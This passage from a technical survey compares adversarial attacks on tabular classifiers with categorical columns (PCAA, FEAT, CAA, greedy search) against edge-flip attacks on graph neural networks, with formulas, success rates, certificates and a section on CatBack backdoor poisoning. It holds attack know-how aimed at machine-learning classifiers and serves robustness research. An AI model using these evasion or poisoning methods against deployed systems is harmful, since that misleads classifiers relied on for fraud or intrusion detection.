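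| Greedy search | 66.1% | 71.3% | 79.4% | 91.2% |
| Greedy search, columns ranked by gradient | 41.5% | 63.7% | 70.8% | 82.4% |
| PCAA | 67.6% | 80.5% | 88.4% | 96.6% |

With five changes, PCAA succeeded on 96.6% of the rows and greedy search on 91.2%. With two changes, the near-exhaustive search had a slightly higher success rate, but it took 2,028 seconds, compared with 14 for PCAA. PCAA's running time barely depends on the number of changes allowed, whereas the number of combinations for the near-exhaustive search rises from 1.2 million for two columns to about $1.6\times10^{15}$ for five.

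This advantage depends on the number of categories. In a dataset of gene fragments, each of the 60 positions has only five possible values, so any five positions have 3,125 combinations. Near-exhaustive search finished in 8 seconds and succeeded on 92.6% of the fragments, while PCAA took 3 seconds and succeeded on 92.9%. With three changes, the search was faster and slightly more successful than PCAA.

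The greedy attack here is weaker than the one Bao and colleagues used, because it chooses its columns at the start and never ranks them again. PCAA's lead over it therefore doesn't establish that PCAA beats the strongest greedy search. FEAT wasn't in the comparison, and its success rate can't be reliably compared with PCAA's across the two papers. With five changes on the same intrusion data, the stronger greedy search succeeded on 80% of the rows in the tests of Bao and colleagues, while the weaker one succeeded on 91.2% in the tests of Xu, He and colleagues. Differences in the trained classifiers or the test rows must have had a larger effect than the gap between FEAT's 92% and PCAA's 96.6%.

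PCAA's result on AG's News, a collection of news articles, looks too good. It succeeded on 46.3% of the texts with a single change, compared with 41.2% for near-exhaustive search, which tries every possible change when the budget is one. The search keeps the change with the highest loss, and with several classes that change doesn't always alter the prediction, but this seems unlikely to explain a five-point gap. PCAA may have benefited from checking 100 rows for success where the search checked one.

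With one change on the intrusion data, ranking the columns by gradient instead of by trial lowered the search's success rate from 66.1% to 41.5%, because the column with the largest gradient was often the wrong one to change. FEAT is less prone to this error because it shortlists several columns.

PCAA is a gradient method, so a defender can run it on many rows at once. This makes it practical for adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked examples. On AG's News, training on PCAA's examples lowered the error rate under near-exhaustive search, an attack not used in training, from 83.1% to 50.7%, while the error rate on clean text rose from 8.7% to 14.6%.

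### Image attacks that leave the categories alone

Most tables mix categories with numbers, and many researchers have attacked them by adapting methods made for images. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 papers describing 61 attacks. They classified 19 as gradient-based, and 13 of those were adapted from image attacks. Besides PCAA, their list includes one other gradient attack designed for categories, a 2023 method by Nandy and colleagues. Like PCAA, it relaxes the one-hot entries, but it puts the number of edits directly into the loss, along with a term that controls how spread out the distributions are.

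*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested five image attacks on four classifiers, three of them neural networks. Three of its eleven datasets have categorical columns: Adult (census data), COMPAS (criminal justice) and Electricity (electricity prices). Against the neural networks, four of the attacks changed almost none of the one-hot entries. On Adult and COMPAS, they changed at most 1% of these entries but, in most cases, 72% to 99% of the numerical values.

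He and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards numerical columns, and much of it is explained by how the attacks limit or minimize the size of a change. Two of the four attacks could change any entry by at most 0.3, so they could never turn a 0 into a 1. The other two look for the shortest change that fools the classifier. Replacing a category moves two entries by 1 each, a distance of about 1.41. A few small changes to numbers cover much less distance, and DeepFool, one of the shortest-change attacks, needed an average of only 0.30 to 0.41 on Adult.

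PGD was the exception, changing about half of the one-hot entries. These can't all be real category changes, although the benchmark presents them as a sign that PGD can handle categories. Adult's eight categorical columns take up 99 one-hot entries, and replacing the category in every column would change only 16 of them. Most of the entries PGD changed must therefore belong to columns with fractional values or several categories at once. The same is true of logistic regression, where three attacks changed 40% to 52% of the entries.

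PGD also evidently made larger changes than its stated budget allowed. With a limit of 0.3 on each of Adult's 105 inputs, the total distance can't exceed 3.07, but the benchmark lists an average of 4.42 for one of the neural networks.

The benchmark's results mean that a classifier that resists these five attacks may never have been tested on a valid change to a categorical column. They aren't evidence that categories are hard to attack, because the benchmark did not include FEAT, PCAA or greedy search.

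### Keeping the row consistent

A row may be impossible even when every column holds a permitted category. Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish rules for single columns from relations between columns. Some columns, such as date of birth, can't change at all, while others must stay within a range or a fixed set of categories. Relations are harder to respect because changing one column may require changing another. For example, an applicant's total debt must equal the sum of mortgage and card debt.

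Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, describe how Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD) handles such relations. It turns each rule $\omega$ into a differentiable penalty that is zero when the row obeys the rule, and takes steps of the form

$$x^{t+1}=R_\Omega\Big(\Pi\Big(x^t+\eta_t\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x\big[\mathcal L-\textstyle\sum_{\omega\in\Omega}\text{penalty}(x^t,\omega)\big]\Big)\Big).$$

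The operation $\Pi$ keeps the row within the distance budget, and $R_\Omega$ repairs inconsistent values. Suppose a step raises the mortgage from 100 to 110 and lowers the total debt from 120 to 115, while the card debt stays at 20. The mortgage and card debt now sum to 130, so $R_\Omega$ sets the total to 130. CAPGD also adjusts its step size $\eta_t$ according to how the loss has been changing.

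The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then applies MOEVA, a slower genetic search, to the rows where CAPGD failed. MOEVA searches for a row that changes the prediction, stays close to the original and obeys the rules. CAA is up to five times faster than running MOEVA on every row.

CaFA, another attack built on PGD, extracts its rules from the data. It forbids combinations of values that never appear in the same row, such as "never married" and "husband". After a gradient attack limited to a few columns, a logic solver changes the row so that it breaks no rule. This saves the attacker from writing the rules, but a combination may be absent from the data only by chance. Djilani and colleagues couldn't use CaFA in their tests because the step that extracts the rules doesn't scale to tables with many rules.

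Researchers used CAA to attack tabular foundation models, large pretrained networks that classify a new row by comparing it with labelled examples supplied alongside it. On a table of credit applications with 28 columns and nine rules, CAA reduced accuracy on the class under attack to 8.5% for one such model, TabPFNv2, and 10.2% for another, TabICL. The most robust conventional neural network kept 52.6% accuracy. The attacks could alter numbers as well as categories, so the figures don't measure how vulnerable the categorical columns are on their own.

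An edited row can obey every rule and still be a poor adversarial example, because the edit may change the correct label. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the case of a loan applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". This single edit makes the applicant a greater risk, so a model that now refuses the loan may be right. Gosch and colleagues measured the same problem on synthetic graphs, where adding a few edges often changed the correct class.

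Counting columns also treats every change as equally easy, but a fraudster can switch payment methods more easily than he can acquire an older bank account. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, a 2022 attack by Kireev and colleagues gives each permitted change a real-world cost and searches for the lowest-cost sequence of changes that flips the prediction.

### Poisoning through numeric codes

All of these attacks alter a row after training. In a backdoor attack, the attacker instead poisons the training data by adding a trigger, such as a particular combination of values, to some rows and labeling them with a target class. The trained model works normally on ordinary rows but predicts the target class when the trigger is present, so accuracy tests may not reveal the attack.

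*CatBack* (2025) extends this to categorical columns by converting each category into a number. The attacker can then use gradients to design one trigger for both categorical and numerical columns. This encoding needs one number per column, whereas a one-hot relaxation needs one per category.

But the codes also give the categories an order and a spacing that they don't have. If card, transfer and cash have the codes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, a small increase can turn a card payment into a transfer, while changing it to cash takes a much larger one. With different codes, the same increase might change the payment to cash or not change it. If the table stores the categories themselves, the attacker also has to convert the altered numbers back, and any value between two codes must become one category or the other.

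## Graph edits and category changes compared

An edge is either present or absent, while a table column may hold any of a thousand values. This difference affects the attacks, but several other differences between PGD on graphs and PCAA on tables are choices that an attacker could have made differently.

### Two values or many

A relaxed edge flip or attribute bit is a number $s$ in the interval from 0 to 1. A relaxed categorical column is a list of $d$ nonnegative numbers, one for each category, that add up to 1. The possible lists form a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. The discrete choices are the endpoints of the interval and the corners of the simplex.

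The numbers have to add up to 1 because one category must replace another. If each category could be flipped independently, the attacker could record a payment as both a transfer and cash, or as neither.

With $d=2$, the two relaxations are the same. Suppose a word is absent from a document and the attacker adds it with probability $s$. As a column with the categories "absent" and "present", it has the distribution $(1-s,\,s)$. If the two categories have embeddings $e_0$ and $e_1$, the classifier receives

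$$(1-s)\,e_0+s\,e_1=e_0+s\,(e_1-e_0),$$

which is the original value plus $s$ times the change. The relaxed graph $A+C\circ S$ has the same form.

So the difference depends on how many values each variable can take, which doesn't always separate tables from graphs. The malware table that Bao and colleagues attacked has 5,000 yes-or-no signatures per program, and the 2,879 word attributes in the Cora-ML graph are also yes-or-no variables. In a molecular graph, two atoms may have no bond or a single, double or triple bond, so each pair of atoms is like a table column with four categories.

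PGD's budget also carries over to categories. If column $i$ originally holds the category $x_i$, its chance of changing is $1-\pi_{i,x_i}$, and these chances may add up to at most $\Delta$. Suppose a gradient step moves the column's list to $a_i$. The closest permitted list is

$$\pi_i=\Pi_{\text{simplex}}\big(a_i+\mu\,e_{x_i}\big),$$

where $e_{x_i}$ is the one-hot vector of the original category and $\Pi_{\text{simplex}}$ finds the nearest point of the simplex. Every column gets the same bonus $\mu$ for staying as it is, and the attacker finds $\mu$ by bisection, as he does for edges.

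For example, a card payment might have weights of $(0.6, 0.7, 0.2)$ for card, transfer and cash after a gradient step. Without a bonus, the projection gives about $(0.43, 0.53, 0.03)$, so the payment type has a 57% chance of changing. With $\mu=0.3$, the projection gives $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$, and the chance falls to 40%. For two categories, the formula reduces to the projection that Xu and colleagues derived for edges, apart from a factor of 2 in $\mu$ and in the step size.

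Xu, He and colleagues use a soft penalty in PCAA instead of this projection, but nothing about categories requires that.

### Fractional inputs or sampled ones

PGD computes its gradient at a single fractional graph. PCAA draws several nearly discrete rows and averages their gradients. An attacker could swap the two methods. With $d=2$, the Gumbel-softmax becomes

$$x'=\text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\log\frac{s}{1-s}+\ell}{\tau}\right),$$

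where $\ell$ is random noise from the logistic distribution and $\tau$ is the temperature, so it would work for edges too.

A loss that depends on a single bit illustrates the drawbacks of each method. Let the loss be $x^2$, which is 0 without the flip and 1 with it. If the attacker flips the bit with probability $s$, the expected loss is $s$, so its slope is always 1. The table compares the methods' estimates of this slope at $s=0.1$.

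| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the fractional point | 0.20 | 0 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 1 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 0.1 | 0.93 | 4.5 |

The fractional gradient has a large bias and no variance, so repeating the calculation doesn't reduce the error. Lowering the temperature removes most of the bias but makes each estimate very noisy. Averaging 100 draws would reduce the standard deviation from 4.5 to 0.45 but take 100 times the computation. PGD's 200 steps take 200 gradient computations, plus 20 evaluations for the final draws. PCAA needs one gradient computation per draw per step, so 200 steps with ten draws each would take 2,000.

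The noise is a bigger problem on a graph because there are so many possible flips. If an attacker spreads 399 flips evenly over Cora-ML's 3.9 million node pairs, each pair has about a one in 10,000 chance of being flipped. At a temperature of 0.1, a pair gets a noticeable gradient only when the noise brings it close to flipping, which happens roughly once in 10,000 draws. The fractional graph, by contrast, gives every pair a gradient at every step.

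Raising the temperature would cause a different problem, because sampled graphs would go over the flip budget. At a temperature of 1, the average sampled value is about eight times the flip probability, so a sampled graph would contain the equivalent of about 3,270 flips instead of 399. At 0.1, it would contain the equivalent of about 406. A table row with 20 columns can't go nearly as far over budget, since at most 20 columns can change. PGD's biased gradient is therefore a more sensible choice for a whole graph than the one-bit example suggests, and sampling is more attractive for a short row.

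Sampling also doesn't help an attacker find flips that work only together. In the earlier loss $s_1s_2-0.1(s_1+s_2)$, each flip alone is useless but the pair does a lot of damage. If the attacker draws the two flips independently, the expected loss has the same formula, so sampling has no bias to remove. Neither method makes progress from $s_1=s_2=0$. Starting at $s_1=s_2=0.2$ would solve the problem for both, because the slopes are then $+0.1$.

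### One graph, many predictions

A GCN on a graph without edges is an ordinary table classifier. Only the self-loops remain, so the normalised adjacency matrix is the identity, and the model processes each node's attributes separately. Edges make one node's prediction depend on another's data.

In a two-layer GCN, flipping an edge can change the prediction for any node within two steps of either endpoint. If every node had 5.68 neighbours, the average in Cora-ML, and no neighbourhoods overlapped, about 66 nodes would be within that range, though most would keep their predicted class. A test-time edit to a table row normally affects only that row's prediction.

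This coupling can help the attacker, because one flip may mislead several nodes. It can also hinder the attacker. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, point out that misleading one group of nodes may require an edge that must be absent to mislead another group. The attacker has only one graph, so in that case they have to choose which group to mislead.

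Earlier certificates ignored this. They checked each node separately and counted the nodes whose predictions no permitted edit could change, which in effect let the attacker use a different graph against each node. If $f_n(G')$ is the prediction for node $n$ on the attacked graph $G'$, the two ways of counting are related by

$$\sum_n\min_{G'}\mathbf 1[f_n(G')=f_n(G)]\ \le\ \min_{G'}\sum_n\mathbf 1[f_n(G')=f_n(G)].$$

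The left side counts the nodes that survive every separate attack, and the right side counts those that survive the worst single graph. The two sides are equal for a table in which each row has its own budget, because the attacker can choose the worst edit for each row independently.

Schuchardt and colleagues calculate a tighter lower bound on the right side. For an attacker who adds attributes, let $p_n$ be the smallest number of additions at which the single-node certificate for node $n$ fails. They then look for the placement of additions that brings the most nodes to their $p_n$, counting for each node only the additions close enough to affect it. Suppose three nodes have separate neighbourhoods, each has $p_n=2$, and the total budget is 2. The single-node certificates guarantee none of the three predictions, but the collective certificate guarantees two, because two additions are enough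 to bring only one node to its $p_n$.

On Citeseer, this raised the average number of certifiable attribute changes from 7 to 351. The model's robustness was unchanged, but the old method had underestimated it by allowing an attack that nobody could carry out.

Table rows can also share a budget, but that problem is much easier. If four rows need 1, 2, 2 and 5 changes and the total budget is 5, the attacker should choose the first three. Geisler and colleagues' rule of attacking the easiest nodes first assumes independence, which holds only approximately for a GCN but exactly for an ordinary table classifier. Independence also lets PCAA optimise each row's probabilities separately, while PGD must find one set of flips that works against all the nodes together.

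Rows in a table aren't always independent. A fraud table may have a column that counts recent payments from the same card, so adding a payment would change other rows too. An attacker who edited one of the labelled examples supplied to a tabular foundation model could affect every prediction.

When an attacker poisons a training row in an ordinary table, the edit affects predictions on test rows only through the trained weights. On a graph, an edit can also affect predictions on test nodes directly.

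### Counting the choices

With $N$ columns of $d$ values each, there are $\binom Nk(d-1)^k$ ways to change exactly $k$ columns. When $d=2$, the second factor is 1, leaving $\binom Nk$, the number of ways to choose $k$ edge flips from $N$ possible ones. The table compares a row of the intrusion data, which has 20 columns of 1,103 values, with edge attacks on Cora-ML.

| Number of edits | One intrusion report | Edges of one Cora-ML node | All Cora-ML edges |
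|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,040 | 2,809 | $3.9\times10^6$ |
| 2 | $2.3\times10^8$ | $3.9\times10^6$ | $7.8\times10^{12}$ |
| 5 | $2.5\times10^{19}$ | $1.5\times10^{15}$ | $8.0\times10^{30}$ |

For the same number of edits, there are more possible combinations in the intrusion report than in a direct attack on one node, but far fewer than in an attack on the whole graph. Two category changes allow more combinations than two edge flips at a single node, but fewer than three flips. A global attack also has a much larger edit budget in practice.

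Other tables are larger. The malware attacks allowed 14 changes among 5,000 signatures, or about $7\times10^{40}$ combinations. But the number of combinations is a poor guide to how hard an attack is. Even a random shortlist of signatures worked well on the malware data, because all the signatures had similar effects, and many edge flips on a citation graph are nearly interchangeable too.

A large number of categories can also make the classifier itself easier to mislead. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, argue that some rare values will appear more often in one class purely by chance, and the classifier will learn to treat them as evidence. They call these values spurious tokens. If $V$ uninformative tokens each have probability at most $p$ and the training data contains $D$ tokens in total, the expected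 number of spurious ones is at least

$$V\left(1-\Phi\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)\right),\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1D\left(\frac1p-1\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\gamma$ is how large the log-ratio between the two classes must be for a token to count as spurious.

With 100,000 tokens of training data and 1,000 uninformative tokens, each with a probability of one in 10,000, the formula predicts that at least 14 of the uninformative tokens will look twice as common in the attacker's chosen class as in the other. This bound is loose because, when the classes are balanced, the true variance is four times the value used in the proof. Using the true variance gives roughly 140.

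A GCN uses the same weights for every pair of nodes, so no edge has its own learned weight that could pick up a spurious correlation. Each word in the node attribute matrix does have its own weights, so attribute attacks could exploit spurious tokens in the same way as attacks on tables.

### Are categorical attacks more general?

Bao and colleagues describe FEAT as domain-agnostic, and they varied the domain but kept to neural networks that are easy to differentiate. Foth and colleagues varied the model and had to build a separate relaxation for each graph transformer. Because the two papers varied different things, they don't show that categorical attacks are more general than graph attacks.

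The neural networks that FEAT and PCAA attack accept a blend of categories without modification, just as a GCN accepts a fractional edge. A decision tree, a common model for tables, has no useful gradient, so FEAT's shortlist and PCAA's updates would both need a differentiable substitute for the tree, much as the attack on Graphormer needed one for shortest paths. FEAT with a random shortlist would still work on a tree without a substitute, since it only needs the model's scores.

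Other claims of generality rest on a narrow range of tests. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) proposed a framework for any discrete data and tested it on text classifiers. The framework included a learned sampling distribution, five years before PCAA. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) suggests that its framework could also be used on malware and spam. The paper's proof of submodularity, which would justify greedy search, covers two classes of text classifier, one of them a recurrent network with one-dimensional hidden units.

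Moving the methods between graphs and tables would take some work:

| Method | What transfers | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, from edges to columns | Gradient steps and a hard budget | Project each column onto a simplex |
| PCAA, from columns to edges | Sampling with two categories per pair | Control the noise over millions of pairs |
| FEAT, from columns to edges | Gradient shortlist and scoring of whole edits | Avoid storing a gradient for every pair |
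| Random blocks, from edges to columns | Searching part of the space at a time | Sample categories instead of node pairs |

FEAT's bandit would probably be less useful on edges. When it returns to a column with 1,103 values, it can try a new value. A node pair has only one alternative, so returning to it can only undo the flip or measure the same flip again after other edits. FEAT succeeded on most of the malware programs, whose columns also have one alternative each, but the random shortlist did nearly as well there. Random blocks could be useful for very wide tables, such as the hospital records in Bao and colleagues' tests. Each record has up to 200 visits with 4,130 possible codes per visit, or up to 826,000 indicators to relax.

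Rules about permitted edits are harder to transfer between graphs and tables than the search method. A few rules have the same form in both settings. Xu and colleagues restrict a targeted attack by fixing the flips at zero for nodes that aren't targets, and Dyrmishi and colleagues similarly describe attacks that mask columns such as date of birth. Rules that connect several entries differ much more. For example, an edited retweet network must remain a tree, while a loan applicant's debts must add up to the stated total.

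An attack that accounts for these rules can be stronger as well as more realistic. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) introduced CAA for tables because existing gradient attacks handled categories, unchangeable columns and relations between columns badly. CAA beat all the existing attacks in 17 of 20 settings and lowered accuracy by up to 21.9 points more than MOEVA, the best search attack.

Kuleshov and colleagues came closest to testing generality directly, by running one algorithm on text, DNA and graphs. The algorithm is a beam search that tries every permitted change of one symbol and keeps the best few results, so it needs no relaxation. The user supplies a distance function that defines which inputs count as equivalent. For DNA, the attack may replace a group of three letters only with another that encodes the same amino acid, which leaves the protein unchanged. These replacements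 lowered a recurrent network's accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9%.

For graphs, the attack could only relabel the nodes. It reduced a GCN's accuracy from 65.4% to 30.1% on a protein dataset and from 68.9% to 21.2% on NCI1, a second bioinformatics dataset. Relabelling shouldn't affect a GCN that sums or averages its node representations to classify the whole graph, so either this model depended on the order of the nodes or the attack changed the graph itself. Kuleshov and colleagues describe the edit as a permutation of the adjacency matrix's rows, but a true relabelling has to permute the columns in the same way. In either case, the experiment provides little evidence about edge flips.

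No published study appears to have run the same relaxation on both edge flips and categorical columns. Success rates from separate studies don't show which kind of data is easier to attack, because the studies measure different things. PCAA's highest success rate on the intrusion data came from a budget that let it change up to a quarter of the columns in each row. EvA lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML with one budget shared by all the attacked nodes.

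A fairer experiment would start with a graph that has binary attributes and run the same attribute attack twice, with the edges and without them. Both runs would have the same budget and number of possible edits, so the comparison would isolate the effect of linking the rows. Giving the attributes more than two values would then test the effect of the simplex separately.
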